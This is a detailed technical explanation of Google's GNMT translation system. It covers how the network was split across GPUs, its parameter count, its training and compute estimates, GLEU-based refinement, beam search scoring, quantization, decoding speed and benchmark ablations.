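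Johnson and colleagues added direct connections between encoder and decoder layers in most of their multilingual experiments. They later found that these connections had a negligible effect, though a network trained with them still needs them afterwards.

### Splitting the network across eight GPUs

For speed, Google spread the layers of each copy of the network across eight GPUs, usually in one machine, and designed the network so the layers could work at the same time. This is why attention takes its query from the bottom decoder layer, even though that layer has done the least processing, and why only one of the encoder's eight layers reads the sentence in both directions.

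Left-to-right layers can work on different tokens at the same time. Layer 3 can process the first token as soon as layer 2 has finished with it, while layer 2 moves on to the second. If every layer takes one unit of time per token and moving data between GPUs takes no time, eight such layers process 13 tokens in 13 + 7 = 20 units, compared with 104 if they ran one after another.

The layer above a bidirectional layer can't start until the whole sentence has been processed, because the right-to-left half reaches the first token last. In GNMT's encoder, only the bottom layer is bidirectional. For a 13-token sentence, that layer takes 13 time units with its two halves running in parallel, and the seven layers above take 13 + 6 = 19 more, for a total of 32. If all eight layers were bidirectional, each would have to wait for the one below it, and the encoder would take 8 × 13 = 104 units. Only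 two GPUs would be busy at any moment, one for each direction.

GNMT takes the attention query from the decoder's bottom layer, so that layer can process the whole sentence without waiting for the layers above it. If the query came from the top layer, the context vector for each token would depend on all eight layers having finished the previous token. Wu and colleagues wrote that this would have removed all parallelism in the decoder, leaving no benefit from using more than one GPU.

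| Part of the network (13 tokens) | GNMT's design | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 32 units | 104 units, with every layer bidirectional |
| Decoder | 20 units | 104 units, with the query from the top layer |

Real savings were certainly smaller, because GPUs have to exchange data and the layers don't all take equally long. The advantage in the decoder also applies mainly to training, when the full human translation is already available. When GNMT translates a new sentence, the bottom layer can't start the next step until the top of the network has chosen a token, because that token is its input.

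It is hard to tell how much quality Google gave up for this speed. Chen and colleagues later rebuilt GNMT with six encoder layers, all bidirectional. Instead of splitting the network across GPUs, they trained more copies of it in parallel, and the total training time was still comparable to GNMT's. Their network scored about two BLEU points higher on English to French. But it also differed from GNMT in several other ways, including how the copies updated their shared parameters, and they didn't test the bidirectional layers separately.

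They kept the query from the bottom decoder layer even though they no longer needed it for parallel work, which suggests it did little harm, if any.

### How many parameters

Wu and colleagues never state how many parameters their network has. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* gives 278 million. Johnson and colleagues give 255 million for what sounds like the same network, with 1,024 nodes and eight layers. Neither paper explains the difference.

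The published design allows a rough check of the parameter count. An LSTM layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 nodes has eight matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, or 8.4 million parameters. With 2,048 inputs it has 12.6 million. The estimate below assumes that each wordpiece has a vector of 1,024 numbers, as in Chen and colleagues' network, and that the upper decoder layers receive the context vector joined end to end with their usual input.

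| Part | Parameters, millions |
|---|---|
| Encoder LSTMs | 79.7 |
| Decoder LSTMs | 96.5 |
| Attention | 2.1 |
| Wordpiece vectors, source and target | 65.5 |
| Final matrix | 32.8 |
| Total | 276.6 |

The total is within 1 percent of 278 million, so the larger figure is probably the full count. This close match also suggests that the source and target sides kept separate vectors despite sharing a vocabulary, because a single set would lower the total to about 244 million.

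More than a third of the network's parameters, 98 million, depend directly on the size of the vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also benchmarked a model based on whole words, with 212,000 source words and 80,000 target words. At the same vector length, its word vectors and final matrix alone would need about 381 million parameters, more than the whole of GNMT.

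## How GNMT was trained, chooses a translation and was served

GNMT's 278 million parameters start as random numbers between −0.04 and 0.04. In the main training stage, the network learns to give high probabilities to human translations. Wu and colleagues also tried an optional second stage, in which the network generates its own translations and learns from their scores.

### Maximum-likelihood training

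For a set of $N$ sentence pairs, let $X^{(i)}$ be the $i$-th source sentence, $Y^{*(i)}$ its human translation and $\theta$ all the network's parameters. The main stage maximises

$$\mathcal{O}_{ML}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(Y^{*(i)} \mid X^{(i)})$$

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. In the invented example of "The cat sleeps", the probabilities 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 become −0.51, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, for a total of −0.89. A network that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 0. *Le* lowers the total most, so raising its probability could increase the total most.

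Each training step uses a batch of 128 sentence pairs. The network predicts each token of the human translation from the source sentence and the translation's earlier tokens. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would change the objective. The step moves the parameters in the direction that improves the objective.

To process more data, Google ran 12 copies of the network (replicas) on separate machines, each with its own batches. The replicas updated one shared set of parameters asynchronously, meaning that none waited for the others. This kept the machines busy but made the gradients slightly out of date, because the other 11 replicas each changed the parameters about once while one replica worked on its batch. Each replica used eight GPUs, so the 12 needed 96, which matches the 96 NVIDIA K80s that Wu and colleagues report.

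An unusual batch can produce a huge gradient and badly damage the parameters in one step, so Google capped the gradient's norm (its overall size) at 5. If a batch gave a gradient with a norm of 20, the system divided every entry by 4, which shortened the step but kept its direction.

For the public French data, the schedule was:

| Steps | Update rule | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60,000 | Adam | 0.0002 |
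| 60,000 to 1.2 million | Plain gradient steps (SGD) | 0.5 |
| 1.2 to 2 million | Plain gradient steps (SGD) | Halved every 200,000 steps |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter by its gradient times the learning rate. Adam also divides by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move at a useful speed. The two learning rates in the table therefore aren't comparable.

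In Google's test on the French data, Adam improved much faster than SGD at first, but Adam alone ended at a worse point than Adam followed by SGD. Switching to SGD briefly made the network slightly worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that Adam and SGD follow different paths through the space of possible parameters. Halving the learning rate near the end of training is common practice. A gradient from only 128 pairs is noisy, and smaller steps let the parameters settle.

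The whole training schedule took about six days. If the 2 million steps are the total for all 12 replicas, the network saw 256 million examples, or about seven passes over the French pairs. If each replica counted its own steps, the network would have made about 85 passes. Schuster's slides support the lower number, because their figure of 300 million pairs a week is about 43 million a day, the same rate as 256 million pairs in six days.

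### How much computation it took

Wu and colleagues give the training time and hardware but no total for the computation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. The most cited estimate comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer. They multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed of 2.8 trillion operations per second for a K80:

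$$96 \times 6 \times 86{,}400 \times 2.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{20}$$

"Attention Is All You Need" estimates that training GNMT for English to German took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ floating-point operations. That implies about one day on the 96 GPUs used for English to French, a time the GNMT paper does not report. The English-to-French estimate, $1.4 \times 10^{20}$, is listed for the model after both training stages but counts only the six days of the first. The second stage took about three more days. If it used the same GPUs, the total would be $2.1 \times 10^{20}$.

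OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the production model instead. It uses a peak speed of 8.5 trillion operations per second for the K80 and assumes that the GPU achieves 33 percent of it, which again comes to 2.8 trillion:

$$96 \times 9 \times 86{,}400 \times 8.5 \times 10^{12} \times 0.33 \times \sqrt{10 \times 100} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{21}$$

The square root accounts for the larger corpus. Google's production data was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public data, and OpenAI assumed one pass over it instead of the benchmark model's ten. That makes the training work 10 to 100 times greater, and OpenAI's formula uses the geometric mean of that range, √(10 × 100), or about 32. OpenAI's own total is slightly higher, at $6.9 \times 10^{21}$. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists GNMT at $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ without a derivation. That is exactly the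 result of OpenAI's formula, so the two figures probably come from the same estimate.

The estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations is probably far too high. The nine days it uses appear to include the three days of the second training stage, which Google did not use in its tests on production data. More importantly, it assumes a full pass over the corpus, but according to Schuster's slides, a week of training covered only 15 percent of the English-French data. By the same method, a week on 96 GPUs comes to $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so reaching $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ would take about 40 weeks. The production models trained for more steps than the benchmark ones, but the whole project lasted only thirteen and a half months.

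Even the lower figure measures how long the GPUs were occupied, and they may have been idle for much of that time. OpenAI prefers to count the operations in the network directly when a paper gives enough detail, and the parameter estimate in the previous section makes that possible for GNMT. The LSTM layers, the attention function and the final matrix have about 211 million parameters between them. Each is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and OpenAI's rule of thumb multiplies by three to include the backward pass. With about 30 wordpieces on each side of a sentence pair, that gives

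$$211 \times 10^{6} \times 2 \times 3 \times 30 \times 256 \times 10^{6} \approx 1 \times 10^{19}$$

This count is rough, but it is 14 times lower than $1.4 \times 10^{20}$, and no plausible sentence length would close that gap. It implies that the GPUs did useful arithmetic at 2 or 3 percent of their peak speed, which is believable for a network whose layers wait for one another and pass data between GPUs at every token. NVIDIA's K80 is a board with two processors, and 8.5 trillion operations per second is the speed of the whole board. If Google counted processors, the gap is half as large.

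| Model | Operations | Method |
|---|---|---|
| English-French benchmark model, Vaswani and colleagues | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | GPU time |
| English-German benchmark model, Vaswani and colleagues | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | GPU time |
| Production model, OpenAI | 6.9 × 10²¹ | GPU time, scaled up for the corpus |
| Production model, Epoch AI | 6.6 × 10²¹ | None given |
| English-French benchmark model, counted from the design | about 1 × 10¹⁹ | Operations per token |

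The choice of method affects comparisons with later systems. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training their larger Transformer took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, a sixth of GNMT's French figure. But they assumed that its newer P100 GPUs ran at 9.5 trillion operations per second, close to full speed, and that GNMT's K80s ran at only a third of full speed. OpenAI applied the 33 percent assumption to the Transformer as well and got about $7.7 \times 10^{18}$, an eighteenth of GNMT's figure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) counts only the computation the Transformer needed to match GNMT's quality. It reached that level 68 percent of the way through its training, so on Vaswani's figures it needed a ninth of GNMT's computation. All three ratios depend on the $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ estimate for GNMT. If the true count is nearer $10^{19}$, most of the Transformer's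 advantage came from running its GPUs closer to full speed, and much less from needing fewer operations.

### Reinforcement-learning refinement

During maximum-likelihood training, the decoder always continues from the human translation, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue from its own output. The objective also doesn't directly reward the network for ranking a nearly correct translation above a much worse one. If the human translation is *les clés dans le tiroir sont rouillées*, a version with one wrong ending should be more probable than a jumble of words, but neither version appears in training.

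The second stage has the network write translations and rewards it according to how much they overlap with the human one. It maximises the expected reward:

$$\mathcal{O}_{RL}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{Y \in \mathcal{Y}} P_\theta(Y \mid X^{(i)})\; r(Y, Y^{*(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all possible outputs up to a certain length, and $r$ is the reward for output $Y$ given the human translation. If the network gives probability 0.7 to an output with reward 0.9 and 0.3 to one with reward 0.4, the expected reward is 0.75. Training raises this expected reward by moving probability towards the better output.

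BLEU is a poor reward for this purpose because it was designed for whole test sets. A single sentence scores zero if no four-word sequence matches. Google therefore used its own measure, GLEU, which compares all sequences of one to four tokens in the output with those in the human translation. Precision is the share of the output's sequences that match, recall is the share of the human translation's sequences that match, and GLEU is the smaller of the two.

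The human translation above has seven words, and so 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 22 sequences. Counting whole words as tokens, three outputs compare as follows:

| Output | Matches | Sequences in output | GLEU | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *les clés dans le tiroir sont rouillés* (wrong gender) | 18 | 22 | 0.82 | 80.9 |
| *les clés dans le tiroir* (unfinished) | 14 | 14 | 0.64 | 67.0 |
| *les clefs dans ce tiroir sont rouillées* (variant spelling, "this drawer") | 8 | 22 | 0.36 | 0 |

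Everything in the unfinished output matches, so its precision is 1, but its recall is only 14/22. GLEU takes the smaller number, so the network can't get a high reward by stopping early or padding a translation with extra words. The third output is nearly correct, but BLEU gives it the same score as nonsense because it shares no four-word sequence with the human translation. GLEU still ranks this output below the unfinished one, so GLEU shares BLEU's weakness with synonyms and spelling variants. Wu and colleagues found that GLEU agrees well with BLEU over a whole corpus.

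The sum over all outputs is impossible to compute, since there are about $10^{45}$ sequences of just ten tokens. Instead, GNMT samples 15 translations of each source sentence from its own probabilities and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. If the three outputs in the table were the whole sample, their average GLEU would be 0.61 and the differences would be +0.21, +0.03 and −0.24. The update would make the first output more probable, barely change the second and make the third less probable. Without the subtraction, all three rewards would be positive, and the update would make even the worst output more probable.

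Training on this reward alone can be unstable, so Google kept the original objective in the mixture:

$$\mathcal{O}_{Mixed}(\theta) = \alpha\, \mathcal{O}_{ML}(\theta) + \mathcal{O}_{RL}(\theta), \qquad \alpha = 0.017$$

The weight looks negligible, but the two terms are on different scales. GLEU can't exceed 1. On the French development sentences, the network's log-probability averaged about −1.46 per token, or about −44 for a 30-token sentence. Multiplied by 0.017, that is −0.74, which is about the same size as a typical reward. (This compares the values of the two terms and not their gradients, so it only suggests that both had a real influence.)

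Refinement starts when maximum-likelihood training has converged and stops when BLEU on the development set no longer improves. It uses plain SGD and no dropout, which Wu and colleagues attribute to "various technical reasons". For French, 400,000 steps took around three days. That is about 133,000 steps a day, compared with 333,000 in the first stage, probably because sampling and scoring the translations takes extra work.

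Refinement raised BLEU by about a point on the French test, but human raters did not prefer the refined translations, so Google did not use it in its experiments on production data.

### Choosing a translation

A trained network can assign a probability to any translation, but finding the most probable one requires a search. Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss it. Suppose *La* has a probability of 0.5 as the first token and *Les* has 0.4, but the most likely next token has a probability of 0.3 after *La* and 0.9 after *Les*. The best pair beginning with *Les* has a probability of 0.36, against 0.15 for the best pair beginning with *La*, so a search that commits to *La* would miss the more probable pair.

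GNMT uses beam search, which keeps several partial translations (hypotheses) at once. At each step it extends each one with possible next tokens and keeps the best. Google typically kept 8 to 12 hypotheses, but keeping four or two lowered BLEU only slightly.

Ranking finished translations by probability alone creates a problem, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Longer translations therefore score lower, and the search favors short ones, including those that leave out part of the source. Wu and colleagues first divided the log-probability by the length of the translation. Dividing by the length raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.7 worked better. The final version adds a penalty for source words that received little attention:

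$$\begin{aligned}
lp(Y) &= \left(\frac{5 + |Y|}{6}\right)^{\alpha} \\
A_i &= \sum_{j=1}^{|Y|} p_{i,j} \\
cp(X; Y) &= \beta \sum_{i=1}^{|X|} \log \min(1, A_i) \\
s(Y, X) &= \frac{\log P(Y \mid X)}{lp(Y)} + cp(X; Y)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in the translation and $|X|$ the number in the source. The attention weight $p_{i,j}$ is how much the decoder attended to source token $i$ while writing token $j$, so $A_i$ is the total attention that source token $i$ received. The final score is $s$. The strength of the length normalisation is set by $\alpha$, and that of the coverage penalty by $\beta$. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the 0.017 in the refinement objective. With both at zero, the score is the log-probability.

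In an invented example, two candidates translate the same source sentence and both settings are 0.2. Candidate A has 4 tokens and a log-probability of −3.0, but one source word received a total attention of 0.1. Candidate B has 8 tokens and a log-probability of −3.4, and every source word received a total attention of at least 1.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −3.0 | −3.4 |
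| Length normalisation $lp$ | (9/6)^0.2 = 1.084 | (13/6)^0.2 = 1.167 |
| Normalised score | −2.77 | −2.91 |
| Coverage penalty $cp$ | 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.46 | 0 |
| Final score | −3.23 | −2.91 |

A leads B by 0.40 on probability alone and by 0.15 after length normalisation, but the coverage penalty puts B ahead. Without the penalty, B would win only if $\alpha$ were above 0.34, which is consistent with the higher values that Google found best before it added the penalty.

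The 5 in the length formula weakens its effect on short translations. Without it, going from 4 to 8 tokens would double the number raised to the power $\alpha$. With it, that number rises only from 9 to 13. Wu and colleagues give no reason for choosing 5 and describe the whole formula only as empirically better.

The coverage penalty grows steeply as attention falls. At $\beta = 0.2$, a source token with a total attention of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.14, one with 0.1 adds 0.46, and one with 0.01 adds 0.92. Total attention is capped at 1, so attention beyond that doesn't improve the score, and the coverage penalty doesn't discourage translating a word twice. The penalty is useful only to the extent that attention reflects what the decoder has translated. Some source words need no counterpart, such as the "do" in "Do you know her?", and the decoder may rightly give them little attention. Since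 this would apply to most candidates for the same sentence, it probably changes their ranking very little.

#### The grid search

Google tested every combination of six values of $\alpha$ and six of $\beta$, from 0 to 1, on the 6,003 French development sentences. They did this for a model with maximum-likelihood training only and for a refined one. These are some of the BLEU scores:

| Setting | Before refinement | After refinement |
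|---|---|---|
| No adjustment ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0$) | 30.3 | 32.0 |
| Length normalisation only ($\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0$) | 31.2 | 32.2 |
| Coverage penalty only ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.2$) | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Both ($\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.2$) | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Both at full strength ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$) | 27.2 | 29.5 |

(The scores are well below GNMT's published test scores because the sentences are different.)

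The best setting gained 1.1 points before refinement, but the exact choice hardly mattered within a broad region, and 11 of the 36 combinations reached 31.4. The coverage penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain. On its own it reached 31.4 at every strength from 0.2 to 1, and adding length normalisation didn't improve on this. That would make sense if the short translations that scored too well had mostly skipped something, because penalising the skipped words would also correct the length.

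Strong settings of both adjustments together lowered the score, by 3.1 points at full strength. Both favor longer translations, so the search probably chose ones with unnecessary words, although Wu and colleagues don't report lengths.

After refinement, adjusting the search formula raised the score by at most 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues explain that the refined model has already learned to attend to the whole source sentence, because leaving out or adding words lowers its reward. Even without the adjustment, the refined model beat the unrefined one at its best setting, 32.0 to 31.4. Refinement and the search formula therefore provide some of the same improvement, so testing refinement with a plain beam search would overstate its benefit.

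Google used 0.2 for both settings in most of its experiments, after tuning on internal data. Vaswani and colleagues later used the length formula for the Transformer, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and a beam of four hypotheses, and *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* used the same values.

#### Stopping early

Beam search spends a lot of time on candidates that won't become the final translation. GNMT reduces this work in two ways, both using a threshold of 3.0 on the logarithmic scale. At each step it considers only tokens whose score is within 3.0 of the best token's. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, this excludes any token less than a twentieth as probable as the best one. Once a complete translation exists, GNMT also drops any complete translation whose final score is more than 3.0 below the best, so the search ends soon after finding a good one. Together, these cuts made search 30 to 40 percent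 faster on CPUs than running to a fixed limit of twice the source length.

GNMT can also translate up to about 35 sentences of similar length in parallel. The batch finishes only when its slowest sentence does, but Wu and colleagues found that this adds very little computation.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Even an efficient search has to run the network once for every token it writes. To make each run cheaper, Google replaced most of the network's 32-bit floating-point numbers with small integers, a technique known as quantization. Each weight becomes an 8-bit integer between −127 and 127. For row $i$ of a weight matrix $W$, the system stores one scale $s_i$ and the rounded weights $WQ$:

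$$s_i = \max_j |W_{i,j}|, \qquad WQ_{i,j} = \text{round}\left(\frac{W_{i,j}}{s_i} \times 127\right)$$

For example, a row with the weights 0.50, −0.20 and 0.03 has a scale of 0.50 and is stored as the integers 127, −51 and 8. Converting these back gives 0.500, −0.201 and 0.031, so the largest error is about 0.0015. A separate scale for each row helps because a single scale for the whole matrix would leave few distinct integers for rows with small weights.

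Errors of this size are more dangerous in a recurrent network than in one that processes its input in a single pass. An LSTM layer updates its memory at every token, and with residual connections each layer adds its output to a running total, so small errors can accumulate from token to token and from layer to layer. Google stored both the memory and the running total as 16-bit integers, which have 256 times as many possible values as 8-bit ones.

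An integer can represent a fixed range only, so Google had to stop the totals from growing beyond it. During training, the system clips both of them to the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$:

$$c_t = \max(-\delta, \min(\delta, c'_t))$$

where $c'_t$ is the memory before clipping. The same rule applies to the residual sums. The limit $\delta$ starts at 8.0, which leaves the network nearly free, and shrinks to 1.0 by the end of training. With a range of −1 to 1, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.00003 apart. The system also clips the scores for the 32,000 wordpieces to between −25 and 25 before it turns them into probabilities.

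Training uses full-precision numbers, and clipping is the only change. On the French data, the network with clipping did slightly better on the training objective than one without it. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping discourages overfitting, much as dropout does. After training, the weights can be converted to integers without further adjustment. The matrix multiplications, which require the most computation, run on 8-bit integers, while attention and the conversion of scores into probabilities remain in floating point.

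### Decoding times on three kinds of chip

Google timed the translation of the 6,003 French development sentences on one machine with two Intel Haswell CPUs. It tested the CPUs alone, with an NVIDIA K80 GPU, and with one of Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are chips built for this kind of low-precision arithmetic.

| Chip | Arithmetic | Time, seconds | Time per sentence, seconds | BLEU |
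|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Full precision | 1,322 | 0.22 | 31.20 |
| GPU | Full precision | 3,028 | 0.50 | 31.20 |
| TPU | 8-bit and 16-bit integers | 384 | 0.06 | 31.21 |

Quantization left BLEU unchanged. The network's log-perplexity, a more sensitive measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose half a percent, from 1.4553 to 1.4626.

The GPU took 2.3 times as long as the CPUs, which is surprising because Google trained the network on GPUs. Wu and colleagues give two reasons. The two CPUs together had a theoretical peak speed more than two-thirds that of the GPU, so the GPU had only a small advantage. Beam search then cancelled that advantage because data has to travel between the GPU and the main computer at every step. A 30-token translation needs at least 30 rounds of transfer, during which the GPU sits idle. Training avoids this because the whole human translation is known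 in advance, so the GPU can process it without stopping to choose tokens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their software did not use the GPU's full capacity, so the result reflects Google's decoder software in 2016 more than GPUs in general.

The TPU was 3.4 times as fast as the CPUs and 7.9 times as fast as the GPU. Wu and colleagues credit quantized arithmetic on TPUs, but they didn't time the 8-bit network on the CPUs, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the chip and how much from the arithmetic. The CPUs still looked up the wordpiece vectors and computed attention, so the part that moved to the TPU must have sped up by more than 3.4 times.

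The times per sentence are averages over many sentences and measure how much text a machine can process. A user could wait longer than 0.06 seconds for one sentence, because the system may translate it in a batch with others. Google used CPUs to evaluate experimental models, where speed mattered less, and TPUs for the live service.

These averages allow a rough estimate of how many machines the service needed. If each of the 18 million Chinese-to-English translations a day at launch were a single sentence and took as long as the French ones, about 13 machines with a TPU could handle them, running around the clock. It would take about 46 machines with CPUs alone, or 105 with this GPU and software. The real numbers were certainly higher, since requests often contain several sentences and traffic has peaks.

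## The WMT'14 benchmark: which parts of the design raised the score

On newstest2014, a single GNMT model trained on the public data scored 38.95 BLEU for English to French and 24.61 for English to German, compared with 37.0 and 20.7 for the phrase-based systems that Wu and colleagues used as baselines. They used the benchmark mainly to measure how much wordpieces, reinforcement-learning refinement and combining several networks raised the score. They published no scores for a GNMT with fewer layers or without residual connections, so the evidence on those choices comes from later experiments, most of them also by Google researchers.

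### Words, characters and wordpieces

The first comparison kept eight encoder and eight decoder layers and changed the units of text. The times are seconds per sentence on CPUs.

| Units | French BLEU | French time | German BLEU | German time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 37.90 | 0.22 | 23.12 | 0.30 |
| Characters | 38.01 | 1.05 | 22.62 | 0.80 |
| Mixed words and characters | 38.39 | 0.28 | 24.17 | 0.33 |
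| 8,000 wordpieces | 38.27 | 0.19 | 23.50 | 0.21 |
| 16,000 wordpieces | 37.60 | 0.19 | 24.36 | 0.19 |
| 32,000 wordpieces | 38.95 | 0.21 | 24.61 | 0.19 |
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | | 20.7 | |

(The German character model had 512 nodes per layer, half the usual number.)

The whole-word version of GNMT beat the phrase-based system by 0.9 points on French and 2.4 on German. It had a large vocabulary and used attention weights to copy source words where it would otherwise have left placeholders. Switching to 32,000 wordpieces added 1.05 points on French and 1.49 on German. The larger gain on German makes sense, because a word list covers German less well than French and the smaller German training set contains fewer examples of each word.

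Wu and colleagues say the wordpiece model beat the word model by more than 2 BLEU points on English-to-German, but their table shows a gain of 1.49. Their introduction gives GNMT's German score as 24.17, which is the score of the mixed word/character model. The wordpiece model scores 24.61 in one table and 24.67 in another, and later papers quote both.

On German, the score rises steadily with the size of the wordpiece vocabulary, but on French the 16,000-piece vocabulary did worse than both the 8,000-piece one and whole words. Wu and colleagues don't explain the French result, and chance may be part of the reason. The French score of 38.95 is the average of eight separately trained networks, the best of which scored 39.37. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so a lead of 0.42 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.3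 points between runs.

If the BLEU scores for the 8,000- and 16,000-wordpiece vocabularies came from one run each, the 0.67-point difference between them could be chance. The 1.35-point difference between 16,000 and 32,000 wordpieces would be more than four standard deviations, so it is much less likely to be chance. The 0.11-point lead of characters over words on French is too small to show a real difference.

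### Refinement and ensembles

Refinement raised the French score by about a point and slightly lowered the German one, although it had added about 0.4 points on the German development sentences. The development score probably overstates the benefit of refinement, because Google used it to decide when to stop refining.

| | French BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| One model, refined | 39.92 | 24.60 |
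| Eight models together | 40.35 | 26.20 |
| Eight refined models together | 41.16 | 26.30 |

The last two rows are ensembles. In an ensemble, several networks usually translate the same sentence together, and the system averages their probabilities for each next token. Separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. In an invented example, one network gives the correct form *rouillées* a probability of 0.3 and the wrong form *rouillés* 0.4, while a second gives them 0.5 and 0.2. The first network alone would choose the wrong form, but the averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so the ensemble chooses the correct one.

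Combining eight unrefined models added 1.4 points on French and 1.5 on German, at least as much as wordpieces did, but it takes about eight times the computation. Google used single, unrefined models in its tests on production data, so the record scores of 41.16 and 26.30 came from a system that needs more computation than the one it prepared for Google Translate.

GNMT's lead on French was also narrow. A deep recurrent system from Baidu had scored 37.7 as a single model, or 39.2 with an external alignment model to fill in unknown words. GNMT scored 38.95 without such a model. An ensemble of eight Baidu models had scored 40.4, against 40.35 for eight unrefined GNMT models. GNMT therefore took the French record only through refinement, which did not improve its translations according to human raters. Its lead on German was large, since Baidu's single model had scored 20.6.

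### Did GNMT need eight layers?

Wu and colleagues wrote that the encoder and decoder both had to be deep enough "to capture subtle irregularities" in the two languages. They based this on Google's experience and Sutskever's earlier results with stacked LSTMs.

*Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) tested depth directly. The team worked at Google Brain and included Quoc Le, a co-author of the GNMT paper. Their several hundred training runs took more than 250,000 GPU hours, about 18 times the GPU time of GNMT's main French training run. All the main experiments used English to German, with 4.5 million sentence pairs.

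The experiments started from a small network with one recurrent encoder layer in each direction and two decoder layers. Each layer had 512 units, compared with 1,024 in GNMT. The units were GRUs (gated recurrent units), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate memory. The experiments changed one setting at a time, and each version was trained four times. The scores below are averages on newstest2013, so they are not comparable with GNMT's scores on newstest2014.

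| | No residual connections | Ordinary residual | Dense residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 2 layers | 21.78 | | |
| Encoder, 4 layers | 21.85 | | |
| Encoder, 8 layers | 21.32 | 19.23 | 17.30 |
| Decoder, 1 layer | 21.76 | | |
| Decoder, 2 layers | 21.78 | | |
| Decoder, 4 layers | 22.37 | 17.48 | 21.10 |
| Decoder, 8 layers | 1.42 | 16.99 | 20.97 |

With dense residual connections, each layer receives the output of the layer directly below it and the inputs of all the layers below it. The eight-layer decoder failed completely without some form of residual connection. With residual connections it learned to translate but still did worse than a two-layer decoder. Four decoder layers gained 0.6 points over two, and Britz and colleagues found no clear evidence that an encoder needs more than two layers.

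The failed decoder is consistent with Google's rule of thumb that plain stacks work well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight. The plain eight-layer encoder is also consistent with it, because Britz and colleagues counted the two directions separately. Their encoder was two stacks of four layers, so each word passed through four layers, compared with eight in GNMT.

The results still contradict GNMT's account of depth, because going from one level of encoder to four gained nothing. There are several possible reasons:

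- **Training.** Britz and colleagues used Adam with a fixed learning rate throughout, while Google switched to SGD and then lowered the rate in steps. In their four-layer decoder, ordinary residual connections cut the score by almost five points. That is hard to explain unless the deep networks were training badly, and they themselves called for better ways to optimise deep recurrent networks. Among the eight-layer residual encoders, they report that only one run in four converged.
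- **Placement.** By their formula, residual connections start at the first layer. GNMT's start at the third.
- **Size and data.** Their networks were half as wide as GNMT's, and GNMT's French training set was eight times larger than their German one. A larger network with more data may make better use of extra layers.
- **Interactions.** Changing one setting at a time cannot reveal a combination that works only as a whole, such as depth together with a particular learning-rate schedule.

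Poor training is probably the main reason for the worst scores in the table. But in this small network, even the best eight-layer residual encoder, presumably the run that converged, reached only 21.97, little better than the two-layer average of 21.78.

Several of GNMT's other choices did well in the same experiments:

| GNMT's choice | BLEU | Alternative | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM layers | 22.22 | GRU layers | 21.78 |
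| Additive attention (a small neural network) | 22.47 | Multiplicative attention | 21.78 |
| | | No attention | 11.57 at best |
| Reading in both directions | 21.78 | Two layers, left to right only | 20.98 |
| Beam search with length normalisation | 21.80 | Most likely token at each step | 20.66 |

Only the row on direction needs a caveat, because only the bottom layer of GNMT's encoder reads in both directions. Beam search raised the score by about a point, as much as most changes to the network did. Beams of 3 to 25 candidates gave almost the same score, and 100 candidates gave a lower one. A coverage penalty did not raise the score further when the length penalty was strong enough. Similarly, in Google's own grid search, length normalisation alone came within 0.2 points of the best setting.

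Britz and colleagues combined their best settings in one network, with LSTMs, additive attention and four layers in both the encoder and decoder. It scored 22.19 on newstest2014, 2.4 points below GNMT. They noted that GNMT was far more complex and had no public implementation. The two systems differed in too many ways to tell how much of the gap was due to depth.

### A test outside Google

In *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation*, Miceli Barone, Helcl and colleagues (2017) used layer normalisation to train deeper networks reliably. This method rescales the numbers inside each layer at every step to keep them from growing or shrinking as they pass through the network. It raised their shallow baseline's score by 0.7 to 0.9 points on each of three test sets.

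They also built a small imitation of GNMT, with four layers on each side and GRUs instead of LSTMs. The bottom layer of its encoder reads in both directions, and the layers above it read left to right. They compared this with an alternating encoder, which has two stacks of layers. In one stack, the first layer reads left to right, the next right to left, and so on, and the other stack does the reverse. The scores below are averages over the 2014, 2015 and 2016 English-to-German test sets, calculated from the separate results.

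| Encoder | Decoder | Parameters, millions | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Shallow | 98 | 25.3 |
| GNMT-style | Shallow | 174 | 25.9 |
| Alternating | Shallow | 136 | 26.1 |
| Shallow | GNMT-style | 136 | 25.5 |
| GNMT-style | GNMT-style | 212 | 25.6 |
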